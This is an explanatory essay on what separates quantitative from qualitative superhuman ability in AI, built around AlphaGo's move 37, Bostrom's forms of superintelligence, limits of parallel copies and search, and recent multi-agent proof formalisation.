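# Qualitative and quantitative superhuman ability in AI, and what AlphaGo's move 37 shows

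## What do "quantitative" and "qualitative" superhuman ability mean, and what was move 37?

Move 37 is a move in the board game Go. The computer program AlphaGo played it in Seoul on 10 March 2016, in the second of five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won that game and the match, four games to one. The move put a black stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where experts did not expect one. DeepMind, the Google laboratory that built AlphaGo, put the chance that a human player would choose it at 1 in 10,000, according to the account Google published after the match.

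Move 37 has since become the standard example of a machine finding something that people had missed, and its name is now used for other such discoveries. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent the lab built later, "had its own Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices.

An AI system is quantitatively superior to people when it does what they can do, but faster, for longer or in more copies. It is qualitatively superior when it finds or judges things that human-level thinkers would miss even with much more time or many more people. A pocket calculator is only quantitatively superior, because anyone with paper and enough patience can do the same sums. People who cite move 37 usually have this distinction in mind, and those who admire the move consider it an example of qualitative superiority.

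### The match and the move

Computers mastered noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994 and chess in 1997, according to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016). Go took longer because the board allows about 10^170 positions, and older methods struggled with the number of possible moves and with judging who was ahead. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played at amateur level. In October 2015 an early version of AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Fan ranked far below Lee, who predicted that he would beat AlphaGo by a landslide. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth and lost the fifth.

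In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones stay where they are unless the opponent captures them by occupying every empty point next to them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

Players think about this in terms of territory and influence. Territory is the empty area securely enclosed by a player's stones. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) defines influence as the effect of stones on the area around them. A wall of stones facing the open centre encloses nothing yet, but it will help in every nearby fight. Territory is easiest to enclose at the edge, because the edge forms part of the boundary. Baker and Fan quote a traditional saying that the fourth line brings influence, the third line brings territory, and the second line brings only defeat. A row of stones encloses one point per stone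 on the second line, two on the third, and three on the fourth. This is why the second line encloses too little territory, while a stone on the fourth line is far enough from the edge that an opponent can often invade the space between.

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side towards the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The defender usually extends along the side and takes territory, while the attacker builds a row of stones one line higher and gains influence over the centre. When the enemy stone is on the third line, the defender gets third-line territory and the attacker gets fourth-line influence, a trade players have long considered fair.

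AlphaGo made the same trade one line further up. With move 36, Lee had placed a stone on the fourth line on the right side of the board. AlphaGo, playing Black, answered on the fifth line, at P10 in Go notation. That invited Lee to take territory along the fourth line, at three points per stone instead of two, while Black's influence would start from a line where stones are harder to connect to a secure area. By traditional reckoning, Black gives up too much territory for that influence, so teachers told their pupils not to play there.

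In the commentary that *Learning to Play* (2026) reproduces, Fan Hui recalls that Lee had gone out to smoke when Aja Huang, a DeepMind researcher, placed the stone for move 37 on AlphaGo's behalf. Fan, who was working with DeepMind by then, wrote down "Here?!" Professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee came back, thought for an unusually long time, and eventually resigned after 211 moves.

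### The terms of machine learning

AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, which training changes little by little to improve the program's outputs. AlphaGo's policy network gave each possible move a probability, and its value network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined both with tree search, which means looking ahead by trying sequences of moves and averaging how they turn out.

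Google DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to imitate human experts, using thousands of games they had played against each other. It then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: behaviour that earns a reward becomes more likely. AlphaGo played against versions of itself, which researchers call self-play, and was rewarded for winning.

This works in Go because the game has an exact checker, a procedure that reliably decides whether an attempt succeeded. The rules determine who won, without subjective judgment. Few other human activities have such a reliable checker, but formal mathematics does. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system, treats proving theorems as a game and is rewarded for correct proofs.

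A program trained only to imitate experts is rewarded only for matching their moves, so it doesn't learn to prefer moves they would reject. If the program is instead rewarded for winning, it becomes more likely to play moves that win more often, even ones experts would reject. This is how a program could move beyond human practice.

### What Hassabis and Silver claim for it

In its March 2016 account, Google concluded that AlphaGo can find solutions that people have learned to avoid or would not consider at all, and that similar technology could do so in other fields. The claim about solutions people would not consider is the stronger one. Players can already see a move they have learned to avoid, and could play it by dropping the rule of thumb that makes them reject it. A year later, in *AlphaGo's next move* (2017), Google wrote that the creative moves from Seoul "brought completely new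 knowledge to the Go world".

Hassabis still holds this view. In his tenth-anniversary essay, he writes that the move showed the system's ability to "go beyond mimicking human experts and find entirely new strategies", and that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, makes at least as strong a claim. He said in the documentary about the match that the program "went beyond its human guide", according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). He told MIT Technology Review that the move surprised AlphaGo's makers too, that it lay outside the way of playing people had developed over thousands of years, and that he considers it creative. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, he also calls the method, self-play reinforcement learning, a creative process.

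Silver now applies this idea to AI in general. Harris reports that at a meeting in Heidelberg in September 2025, Silver argued that AI should move from the "era of human data" to an "era of experience", in which systems learn from the results of their own actions. He has since left DeepMind to found a company based on this idea. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he considers large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge.

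Hassabis calls the move a glimpse of what AI might do, but says true invention would take a system that could come up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo found a new strategy within a game that people had already made.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The vocabulary of quantity and quality predates AlphaGo's match. In his 2009 essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the advantages a machine mind would gain from processing power and memory from those it would gain from better architectures and learning algorithms. He called the latter "qualitative", in quotation marks, and thought they were harder to predict and might matter more.

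Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and it distinguishes three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several factors of ten. Bostrom's simplest case is a complete simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

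A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Firms and scientific communities are ordinary collective intelligences, and they do best on problems that split into parts people can solve and verify separately. To illustrate the superintelligent kind, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

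Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He concedes that the notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the human range, so he explains it using minds that lack abilities most humans have. Elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, yet they cannot plan far ahead or use complex language, so the difference is not due to speed or size. Some people cannot recognise a simple tune although the rest of their thinking is normal, which suggests that particular talents depend on particular circuitry. There may therefore be talents that no human has, and a mind with them could be far more capable than ours without more computing power.

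Speed and collective superintelligence are both quantitative in the sense above, because each consists of human-level thinking in larger amounts. Quality superintelligence is qualitative. A reading-group post on the chapter, *Superintelligence 5*, supports this grouping with the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. The post also expresses doubt that collective intelligence is a separate way of being better, since adding members seems to be a means to speed or quality.

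The border between quantitative and qualitative ability is not sharp. Bostrom expects that a collective could become a single mind of higher quality if its members were integrated closely enough. Writers also use "qualitative" loosely. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, point out that an AI on restricted hardware could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. But they also say that ten gigabytes of storage would be enough for this, because the machine could then carry a copy of Wikipedia and have all human knowledge at hand. On the definition used here, an encyclopedia adds quantity, because people wrote it and a person with time can look up the same facts.

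AlphaGo is not a superintelligence by Bostrom's standard, which requires breadth, because it plays only one game. He groups chess programs with calculators and bat sonar, which outperform people only in a narrow domain. The distinction between quantitative and qualitative superhuman ability still applies to a single skill. A Go program might win because it reads out more sequences per second than a professional, or because it judges positions in a way that the professional could not match with any amount of reading.

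### Rare, strong and intelligible

"Beyond human" is too loose a phrase for that question because it combines three properties of a move or an idea: rarity (how unlikely a human was to produce it), strength, and intelligibility (whether experts can explain it afterwards). Philosophers of creativity make similar distinctions. In comparing artificial and biological problem-solving, Halina adopts Margaret Boden's definition of creative products as novel, surprising and valuable. Novelty and surprise correspond roughly to rarity, and value to strength. Boden's definition has no counterpart to intelligibility, which matters much more when the creator is a machine.

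Each of these properties can occur without the others. Most moves that a professional would play once in ten thousand times are bad, so rarity alone doesn't show ability. A program can also be overwhelmingly strong without playing any rare moves, if it always plays what a good professional would play on a good day. And people can play moves that are both rare and strong. In the fourth game, Lee turned a losing position around with his move 78, and DeepMind again estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

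Intelligibility varies independently of the other two. Baker and Fan report that by April 2017 professionals were already trying AlphaGo's new moves in official games. One was an early invasion of the corner, at the point where the two third lines cross. Textbooks had long disparaged this invasion, but AlphaGo made it work by leaving out some of the usual follow-up moves. Few players would have tried it before, yet Baker and Fan could explain its merits in a paragraph. The opposite case is a calculation whose steps are all elementary but which is too long for anyone to hold in mind. People can't follow it because of its length, which is a quantitative difference.

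Rarity, strength and intelligibility each need their own evidence. To judge rarity, we need to know where the figure of 1 in 10,000 came from and what professionals would have considered at the board. The best evidence of strength comes from later programs that play far better than either AlphaGo or Lee. To judge intelligibility, we can check whether people who study the machines' games come to play better and can explain why.

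## Can enough copies or enough time stand in for better thinking?

The definition of qualitative superiority doesn't specify how much extra time, or how many extra people, human-level thinkers may have. With no limit, the category may be empty, because a person with enough paper can carry out any computation, including every step that led AlphaGo to move 37.

### The universality argument

The argument that a better mind is only a faster one with more memory goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 analysis of computation. Turing described a simple machine that could do whatever a clerk does when working by fixed rules with pencil and paper. He then showed that one machine of this type, the universal machine, can imitate any other when given its description. A clerk can also carry out the universal machine's steps by hand. Since an AI system is a program on a computer, a clerk with the program and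 enough paper and time can produce every output the system does.

In an endnote to his chapter on the forms of superintelligence, Bostrom concedes that people can in principle solve every computable problem by working through the steps of a Turing machine very slowly. He keeps quality superintelligence as a separate form because it could do things that people can't do in practice. He also expects that each form could eventually build the others. *Superintelligence 5* summarises this by saying that the forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at now, but have the same "indirect reach".

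The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), because his claim concerns understanding as well as computation. He holds that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that anyone can explain. If some truth seems too hard for the human brain, he argues, the brain lacks only speed or memory, which computers can supply, as pencil and paper did before them. On this view, an AI that could create explanations would be the same kind of person as us. A sympathetic essay, *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, derives this from the Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can carry out anything we would call a computation. In the essay, the only limits are memory and processing speed, "which can always be added on".

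The derivation has a gap, because the Church–Turing thesis concerns which computations a machine can carry out once it has the program. The claim that humans can invent and understand every explanation is a further conjecture, which someone can reject while accepting everything Turing proved. A mind with finite memory can only hold theories up to some size. It might also have a blind spot it never notices, and then it would not know where to add memory.

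### What unlimited time hides

The time needed can be impractically long. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned Go from self-play alone. The published design implies that the larger version of its neural network performs about 17 billion multiplications to evaluate a single position. A clerk doing one multiplication every ten seconds would need more than 5,000 years to do the same. In training, the program ran about 1,600 evaluations before each move, which would take the clerk 8.5 million years.

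Deutsch would answer by giving the clerk a computer. But a professional who consults AlphaGo Zero plays better because AlphaGo Zero is the better player, so Deutsch would be conceding the superiority that the argument was meant to deny.

The clerk could also follow every step without understanding the game, and after 8.5 million years would have a good move but no idea why it was good. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with a thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by looking up symbols in a rulebook, without understanding any of them. Searle's critics reply that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the judgement belongs to the combination. The clerk only carries out the steps, and could do the same for a program that plays Go badly.

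Somebody also has to supply the program. Nobody will find a useful neural network by trying every string of bits, because there are about 10^301 strings of just 1,000 bits, and a useful network is far longer than that. Deutsch can point out that people did find AlphaGo Zero, by writing a training procedure short enough to understand and leaving the rest to machines. This is a good example of indirect reach, because DeepMind's researchers built a much better Go player without becoming better players themselves.

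Finally, "only faster" doesn't distinguish a faster worker from a better method. Suppose two people each have to sort a pile of records. One compares every record with every other, while the second sorts small piles and merges them. The second method needs about 50 times fewer comparisons for a thousand records, and about 17 million times fewer for a billion. No fixed increase in speed makes up for the worse method, because the gap grows with the number of records.

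So the universality argument works if time is unlimited and fails if it is realistically limited. Whether an ability is quantitatively or qualitatively superior is best judged relative to a budget of workers and time. For example, one could ask whether all professional Go players, working for another century, would have found a given idea. Nobody can run that test, but the question has a definite answer, and we can calculate what extra workers and attempts can achieve.

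### Dividing the work among copies

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, pointed out a limit on what parallel machines can gain. Suppose N workers can share out a fraction f of a job, while the remainder has to happen in sequence. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

Suppose a job takes 100 days, and 95 days of the work can be split perfectly among copies. A thousand copies finish that part in a little over two hours, but the other five days of work must be done in sequence, which leaves 999 copies with nothing to do. The whole job gets done 19.6 times faster. Ten copies would make it 6.9 times faster, and a hundred would make it 16.8 times faster. Even a million copies would fall just short of 20 times faster, and no number of copies can exceed 20.

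Speed has no such ceiling, because a faster mind also gets through the sequential part faster. A mind running a thousand times faster finishes the same job in two and a half hours. This is why *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed-based system can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. For example, a person at ten times normal speed would look up a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people would be only a bit faster than one. The post allows one possible exception, that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, but notes that a single fast system could also vary its approach over time.

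Amdahl's formula assumes that workers lose no time coordinating, so real projects speed up less than it predicts. One measured case is FormaTheoria, which a team mostly from Tsinghua University built to turn published mathematics into proofs a computer can check. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that its largest proof network contained 30,298 mathematical statements, and that the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458. If every statement took equally long, that chain alone would cap the speed-up at about 66 times. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system only 4.2 times faster, partly because it made changes one at a time wherever they could affect the whole project.

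The return can be even smaller on ordinary software work. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a command line) with teams of agents on Vibe Code Bench, a programming benchmark. It tested two models, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four set-ups.

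Human science may show the same pattern. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much. If so, the extra scientists added almost nothing, and Bostrom's crowded MegaEarth would gain little from its larger population. Other commenters objected that earlier scientists had taken the easier problems. Lists of famous discoveries are also a poor measure, since they have limited room however much science gets done.

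### Trying many times

Copies can also all attempt the whole problem, and then only one of them has to succeed. This is repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Number of attempts | Success when p is 1 in 10,000 | Success when p is 1 in a billion |
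|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0000001% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | almost 100% | 63% |

DeepMind estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Taken at face value, this means that if 10,000 professionals, a large but not impossible number, had each faced the same position independently, at least one would probably have played the move. The same group would almost certainly not find an idea that each member had a one-in-a-billion chance of finding. Both are unlikely for a human, but only the second seems like something people would miss however many of them tried.

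Nobody would know which of those 10,000 professionals was right. If they voted, the rare move would lose. If they picked one answer at random, the chance of picking the rare move would be 1 in 10,000, the same as with a single attempt. Sampling helps only where a checker can pick out the right answer. Suppose a checker always accepts the right answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. From 10,000 attempts, it would pass about a hundred wrong answers along with the one right one. To be useful, a checker's false acceptance rate has to be about as low as the success rate, or lower. Proof checkers meet this standard, but expert opinion on an unfamiliar idea usually doesn't.

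Copies can do much better than the formula if they share partial results. Suppose a discovery takes nine steps, and a thinker has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. A thinker working alone succeeds once in a billion attempts. Now suppose 50 thinkers each make one attempt at the first step, check their results, share the correct one, and go on to the next step together. The chance that at least one of them gets a given step right is 99.5%, and the chance of completing all nine is about 95%. This works only if the problem breaks into steps and the group can recognise each correct step.

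Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games whose rules and goals players have to work out for themselves. A single copy of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed fewer than 1% of the games. Five copies working separately completed 2.2%, while five that posted their findings to a shared log completed 8.0%. It took 33 copies working separately to match that result.

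In one game, all 64 attempts by a single copy failed, while teams of five identical copies completed it in 65% of their 20 trials. Luck does not explain the difference. Sixty-four failures are compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6%, but even at that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed only 21% of the time.

The same method can carry a model past a human record. On a task of writing the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits at 99.4% accuracy, the best single agent needed 3,160 bytes. The best solution by a person that Park and colleagues knew of took 2,461, and a team of four agents got down to 1,957. (The human solution was an open-source project, so this was not a record that many people had tried to break.)

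These gains depended on feedback that clearly showed progress, such as completing a level or shrinking a file. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks where the available feedback doesn't reliably rank half-finished solutions, two agents that communicated did no better than two that worked separately. The drawbacks of communication also outweighed its benefits when each agent had little computing power.

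Teams of five never completed 21 of the 25 games in the set. Park and colleagues report that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily on the benchmark. A better model has done what five copies of a weaker one could not, which is some evidence that quality matters separately from the number of copies. The evidence is limited because nobody has tested whether a much larger team, such as five thousand copies, would also fail.

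The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that five thousand would help much. His *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) argues that more agents mainly bring speed, and that their gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. Park and colleagues found the opposite trend over a short range. A team of three was worth about 4 times as many separate agents, and a team of five was worth between 6 and 7 times as many. They add that returns may diminish beyond five. Naam also says he has less experimental data than he would like, so nobody should be confident about what happens with a million agents.

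### Exchanging search for trained judgement

Game programs allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can vary how far a program looks ahead without changing its judgement. Silver and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero and measured its strength in Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the share of games each will win. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

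AlphaGo Zero rated 3,055 when it played the move its network ranked highest, without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it used tree search for five seconds per move. On the same scale, the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee rated 3,739. The network alone was therefore nearly as strong as the full program that beat Fan, but it would have lost almost every game to the one that beat Lee. Search, which is a matter of quantity, accounted for the 2,130 points between AlphaGo Zero's two ratings.

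Search added so much to AlphaGo Zero's strength only because the network directed it, so the gain doesn't show that the program's superiority was quantitative. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, also used tree search and was rated only about 1,900. Trained judgement narrows the search to a few moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are, and without it most of the search is wasted.

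AlphaGo Zero's judgement came from search. During training, it searched before each move, and the researchers then adjusted the network so that its output without search came closer to the search's result. The improved network made the next search better, and over 29 million games this large quantity of search gradually improved the quality of the network's judgement. Similarly, after years of reading out sequences, professionals see at a glance what once took them minutes. But the fact that a judgement came from search doesn't settle whether a rival who lacks it could compensate by thinking longer.

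In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how much extra search a program needs to make up for less training. He used Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken chain of stones. Jones trained many programs by a method similar to AlphaGo Zero's, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and varied the computing power used for training and for search during play. He found that one could replace the other at a steady rate. A program with ten times as much training needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well, until there was no search left to remove.

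Conversely, a program with a thousandth of the training would need about 3,400 times as much search on every move of every game to play equally well. So within the range Jones tested, much more thinking does stand in for better judgement. But his boards were small and all his programs learned in the same way, so the result doesn't establish that the rate holds on a 19×19 Go board, or between a program and a human, whose judgement may differ from the program's in more than the amount of training.

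### Perfect play from enumeration alone

Chess has an example that involves no trained judgement. An endgame tablebase lists every possible position with a small number of pieces, together with the result under perfect play. The program that builds it works backwards, first marking every checkmate as lost for the player who is mated. It then marks a position as won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It keeps applying these two rules until no more positions can be marked, and the remaining positions are draws. A player can then play perfectly by looking up the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best result.

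In 2012, researchers in Moscow completed the tables for endings with up to seven pieces, including kings. The tables cover more than 400 trillion positions, and the longest forced win takes almost 550 moves. Even in smaller endings, experts can't see what the winning side is doing. In the ending of rook and knight against two knights, the longest win takes 243 moves before anything decisive happens. The chess writer Tim Krabbé found these moves beyond comprehension, and thought a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

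This play is rare, as strong as play can be, and unintelligible in the long endings, yet it comes from a procedure that a child could follow. At one minute per position, one person would need about 760 million years to complete the seven-piece tables. Eight billion people would need five weeks, not counting the considerable work of keeping records. No real chess federation could afford to make the tables this way, but they contain no insight that the people doing the work would lack. When experts can't explain a machine's move, that doesn't show the machine has a better kind of judgement, because it may only have a longer list of positions already worked out.

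Some tablebase endings become less mysterious with study. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table for queen against rook, which textbooks considered a straightforward win for the queen. The American champion Walter Browne bet that he could win against the table's perfect defence within 50 moves, from a position where 31 were enough, and failed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again and won the rook on the fiftieth move. A 31-move win was short enough for a strong player to learn something useful from the machine's play.

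### Formalising proofs that people already had

The clearest recent cases of quantitative superiority come from mathematics. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. Published proofs already contain the mathematical ideas, but they leave out steps that experts find obvious, and the person formalising them has to fill them all in.

The work suits large teams of agents unusually well. A long proof splits into thousands of smaller statements, many of which don't depend on each other, so fairly little has to be done in sequence. Lean checks each piece exactly, as well as the whole proof. An agent can therefore try a lemma many times, keep the attempt that works and pass it on to the others.

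In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 129 pages in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its Claude model wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been working on the same goal since 2024 and had planned to spend several years on it.

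Martin (2026) recounts in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that adding agents was not enough by itself. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. A shared map fixed this by linking each statement to the smaller ones it depended on, so any agent could see which were ready to work on. Dozens of agents then finished the job with that map and one researcher's direction.

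Anthropic later repeated the proof with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. They took 28.7 hours, about nine times faster than the original 11 days, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra copies because the second team used a newer model and started with 47 lemmas that the first had already proved. The second team also produced a proof one-seventh as long with a third of the output, which suggests that the agents were more efficient as well as more numerous.

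A larger project followed in October, on the classification of finite simple groups, which is a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages by roughly 100 mathematicians. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) reports that Axiom Math staff, directing dozens of agents, formalised all of it in 24 days. Formalising one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, had previously taken 15 people six years. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, lists 715 papers and books and 43.1 million lines of code. A person reading one line per second without sleep would need about 16 months to read the code.

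The agents did more than transcribe. Axiom counted 34 places where the proof had to depart noticeably from the published record. In the most serious case, which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, the team found a problem in a published argument and took another route. The work also produced one new result in group theory. But humans can make repairs of this sort, since mathematicians had already closed a major gap in the same classification, which took them more than 20 years and two volumes totaling 1,220 pages.

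## How did AlphaGo arrive at move 37?

AlphaGo found move 37 by searching through possible continuations, much as a player reads ahead. Its training determined which moves the search tried first and how it evaluated the resulting positions. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the system that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The program that faced Lee five months later kept this design but had better networks.

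### Predicting what a person would play

DeepMind first trained a policy network to imitate people. The training data were about 30 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an internet Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on the server's scale. For each position, training raised the probability the network gave to the move the person had chosen.

This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). In positions it had not seen before, the most accurate version's top-ranked move matched the human player's 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. AlphaGo used a smaller version against Fan Hui. That version matched about 55% of the time, but it was chosen because it needed only 5 milliseconds per position instead of 55, so the search could examine far more positions.

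DeepMind also trained a much simpler predictor for play-outs. In a play-out, the program starts from a position and quickly plays both sides to the end of the game to see who wins. The simple predictor looked only at small patterns of stones and matched the human move just 24% of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds. With it, AlphaGo could play about 1,000 complete games per second on one processor thread.

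### Learning to judge positions

A program that only copies people also needs a way to tell who is ahead. In the *David Silver* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Silver calls the difficulty of judging this the main reason Go was so hard for computers. Good players can look at a messy board and sense who will win, but nobody knew how to program that sense. A million-dollar prize for a program that could beat a professional expired in 2000. The best program at the time lost to a nine-year-old despite getting nine free moves.

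DeepMind's solution was self-play, in two stages. First, a copy of the imitation network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and improved through reinforcement learning. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the improved network beat the original more than 80% of the time. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations before every move.

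The second stage produced the value network. The researchers first trained it on human games, but the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network learns little more from a whole game than from a single position. The researchers therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took just one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.23.

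In each of these games, the imitation network played both sides up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one move completely at random, and the improved network played out the rest of the game. The training example was the position just after the random move, together with the eventual winner. The value network was thus trained on positions that followed moves no sensible player would choose. This is useful preparation for evaluating a move like 37, to which the imitation network gave a very low probability.

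In real games, AlphaGo played better when the imitation network suggested moves than when the improved network did. Silver and colleagues suspect that this is because people consider a diverse set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. So the improved network affected AlphaGo's play only through the value network, and the suggestions were still based on human games.

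### How the search chooses a move

Before each move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations. A simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play through a tree of possible continuations. At each step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result of all earlier simulations that took this move. It runs from −1 (a certain loss for the player making the move) to +1 (a certain win), and 0 means an even game. The second term, u, is a bonus for moves that AlphaGo has not yet examined much. P is the probability that the imitation network gives the move. The total visits are the number of simulations that have passed through this position, and the visits to this move are the number that then took it. The constant c sets how much AlphaGo explores, and DeepMind set it to 5 against Fan.

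When a simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the value network estimates who will win, and a single play-out gives +1 or −1. AlphaGo averages the two numbers and uses the result to update Q for every move along the path. After many simulations, it plays the move with the most visits. Choosing the move with the highest Q would be riskier, because a few lucky results can inflate the average of a move with few visits. If the most-visited move isn't the one with the highest Q, AlphaGo searches for longer.

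The human prior P therefore matters most at the beginning, when it determines how soon a move gets its first simulations. The bonus shrinks each time the search visits the move, and after a few hundred visits the results are almost all that matters. An untried move's bonus grows with the total number of visits, so the search will try even a very unlikely move if it runs long enough.

### An unlikely move in numbers

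Suppose AlphaGo has run 100,000 simulations from a position. The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for c = 5, which comes from DeepMind. The most-visited move has a prior of 50%, 60,000 visits and a Q of 0.10, which corresponds to a 55% chance of winning. Its bonus is 5 × 0.5 × 316 / 60,001, or about 0.01, so its score is about 0.11.

Another move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and no visits, so its Q starts at 0. Its bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × 316 / 1, or about 0.16, which is worth 8 percentage points of winning probability. Its score of 0.16 is higher than the favourite's 0.11, so the next simulation tries it. If the favourite's Q had been higher, at 0.30, the search would not have tried the unlikely move until about 370,000 simulations.

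Now suppose the value network rates the position after the unlikely move at 0.28, a 64% chance of winning, while play-outs from there split evenly between wins and losses. The average of the two is 0.14. If the first play-out happens to be a win, the search continues like this:

| Visits to the unlikely move | Q | u | Q + u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
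| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 0.14 |

By the tenth visit the bonus is almost gone, but the move's results keep it ahead of the favourite. Most further simulations go to it, and after about 60,000 more it has the most visits, so AlphaGo plays it.

If the first play-out is a loss instead, Q falls to −0.36, and AlphaGo doesn't try the move again until it has run about 3.4 million simulations. The same loss wouldn't keep AlphaGo from returning to a move with a prior of 50%, because that move's bonus would still be very large after one visit. A low prior therefore delays a move's first try and also makes AlphaGo more likely to dismiss the move by accident. AlphaGo could probably run millions of simulations, though. The version that beat Fan ran on 1,202 processors, which in theory could complete over a million play-outs per second.

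The example uses the network's raw probabilities as P, but AlphaGo first rescaled them with a setting called a softmax temperature, which was 0.67 in the Fan match. A temperature below 1 normally raises the probability of likely moves and lowers that of unlikely ones. A raw probability of 1 in 10,000 would shrink to a few in a million, which would reduce the bonus from 0.16 to less than 0.01.

An untried move starts at 0, so even a bonus this small is enough if all the leading moves look slightly worse than even. This could have been the case in Seoul. American Go E-Journal (2016) quotes DeepMind's match commentaries, according to which AlphaGo's data favored White, and AlphaGo played Black in the second game. But the balance may have shifted by move 37, and DeepMind may have changed the settings since the Fan match.

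### What "one in ten thousand" measures

The figure appears in Google's March 2016 account, which describes it only as "based on our data". Such estimates come from AlphaGo's imitation network, so the figure is an estimate of how likely a person was to play the move. AlphaGo's estimate of how good the move was is a separate value, Q.

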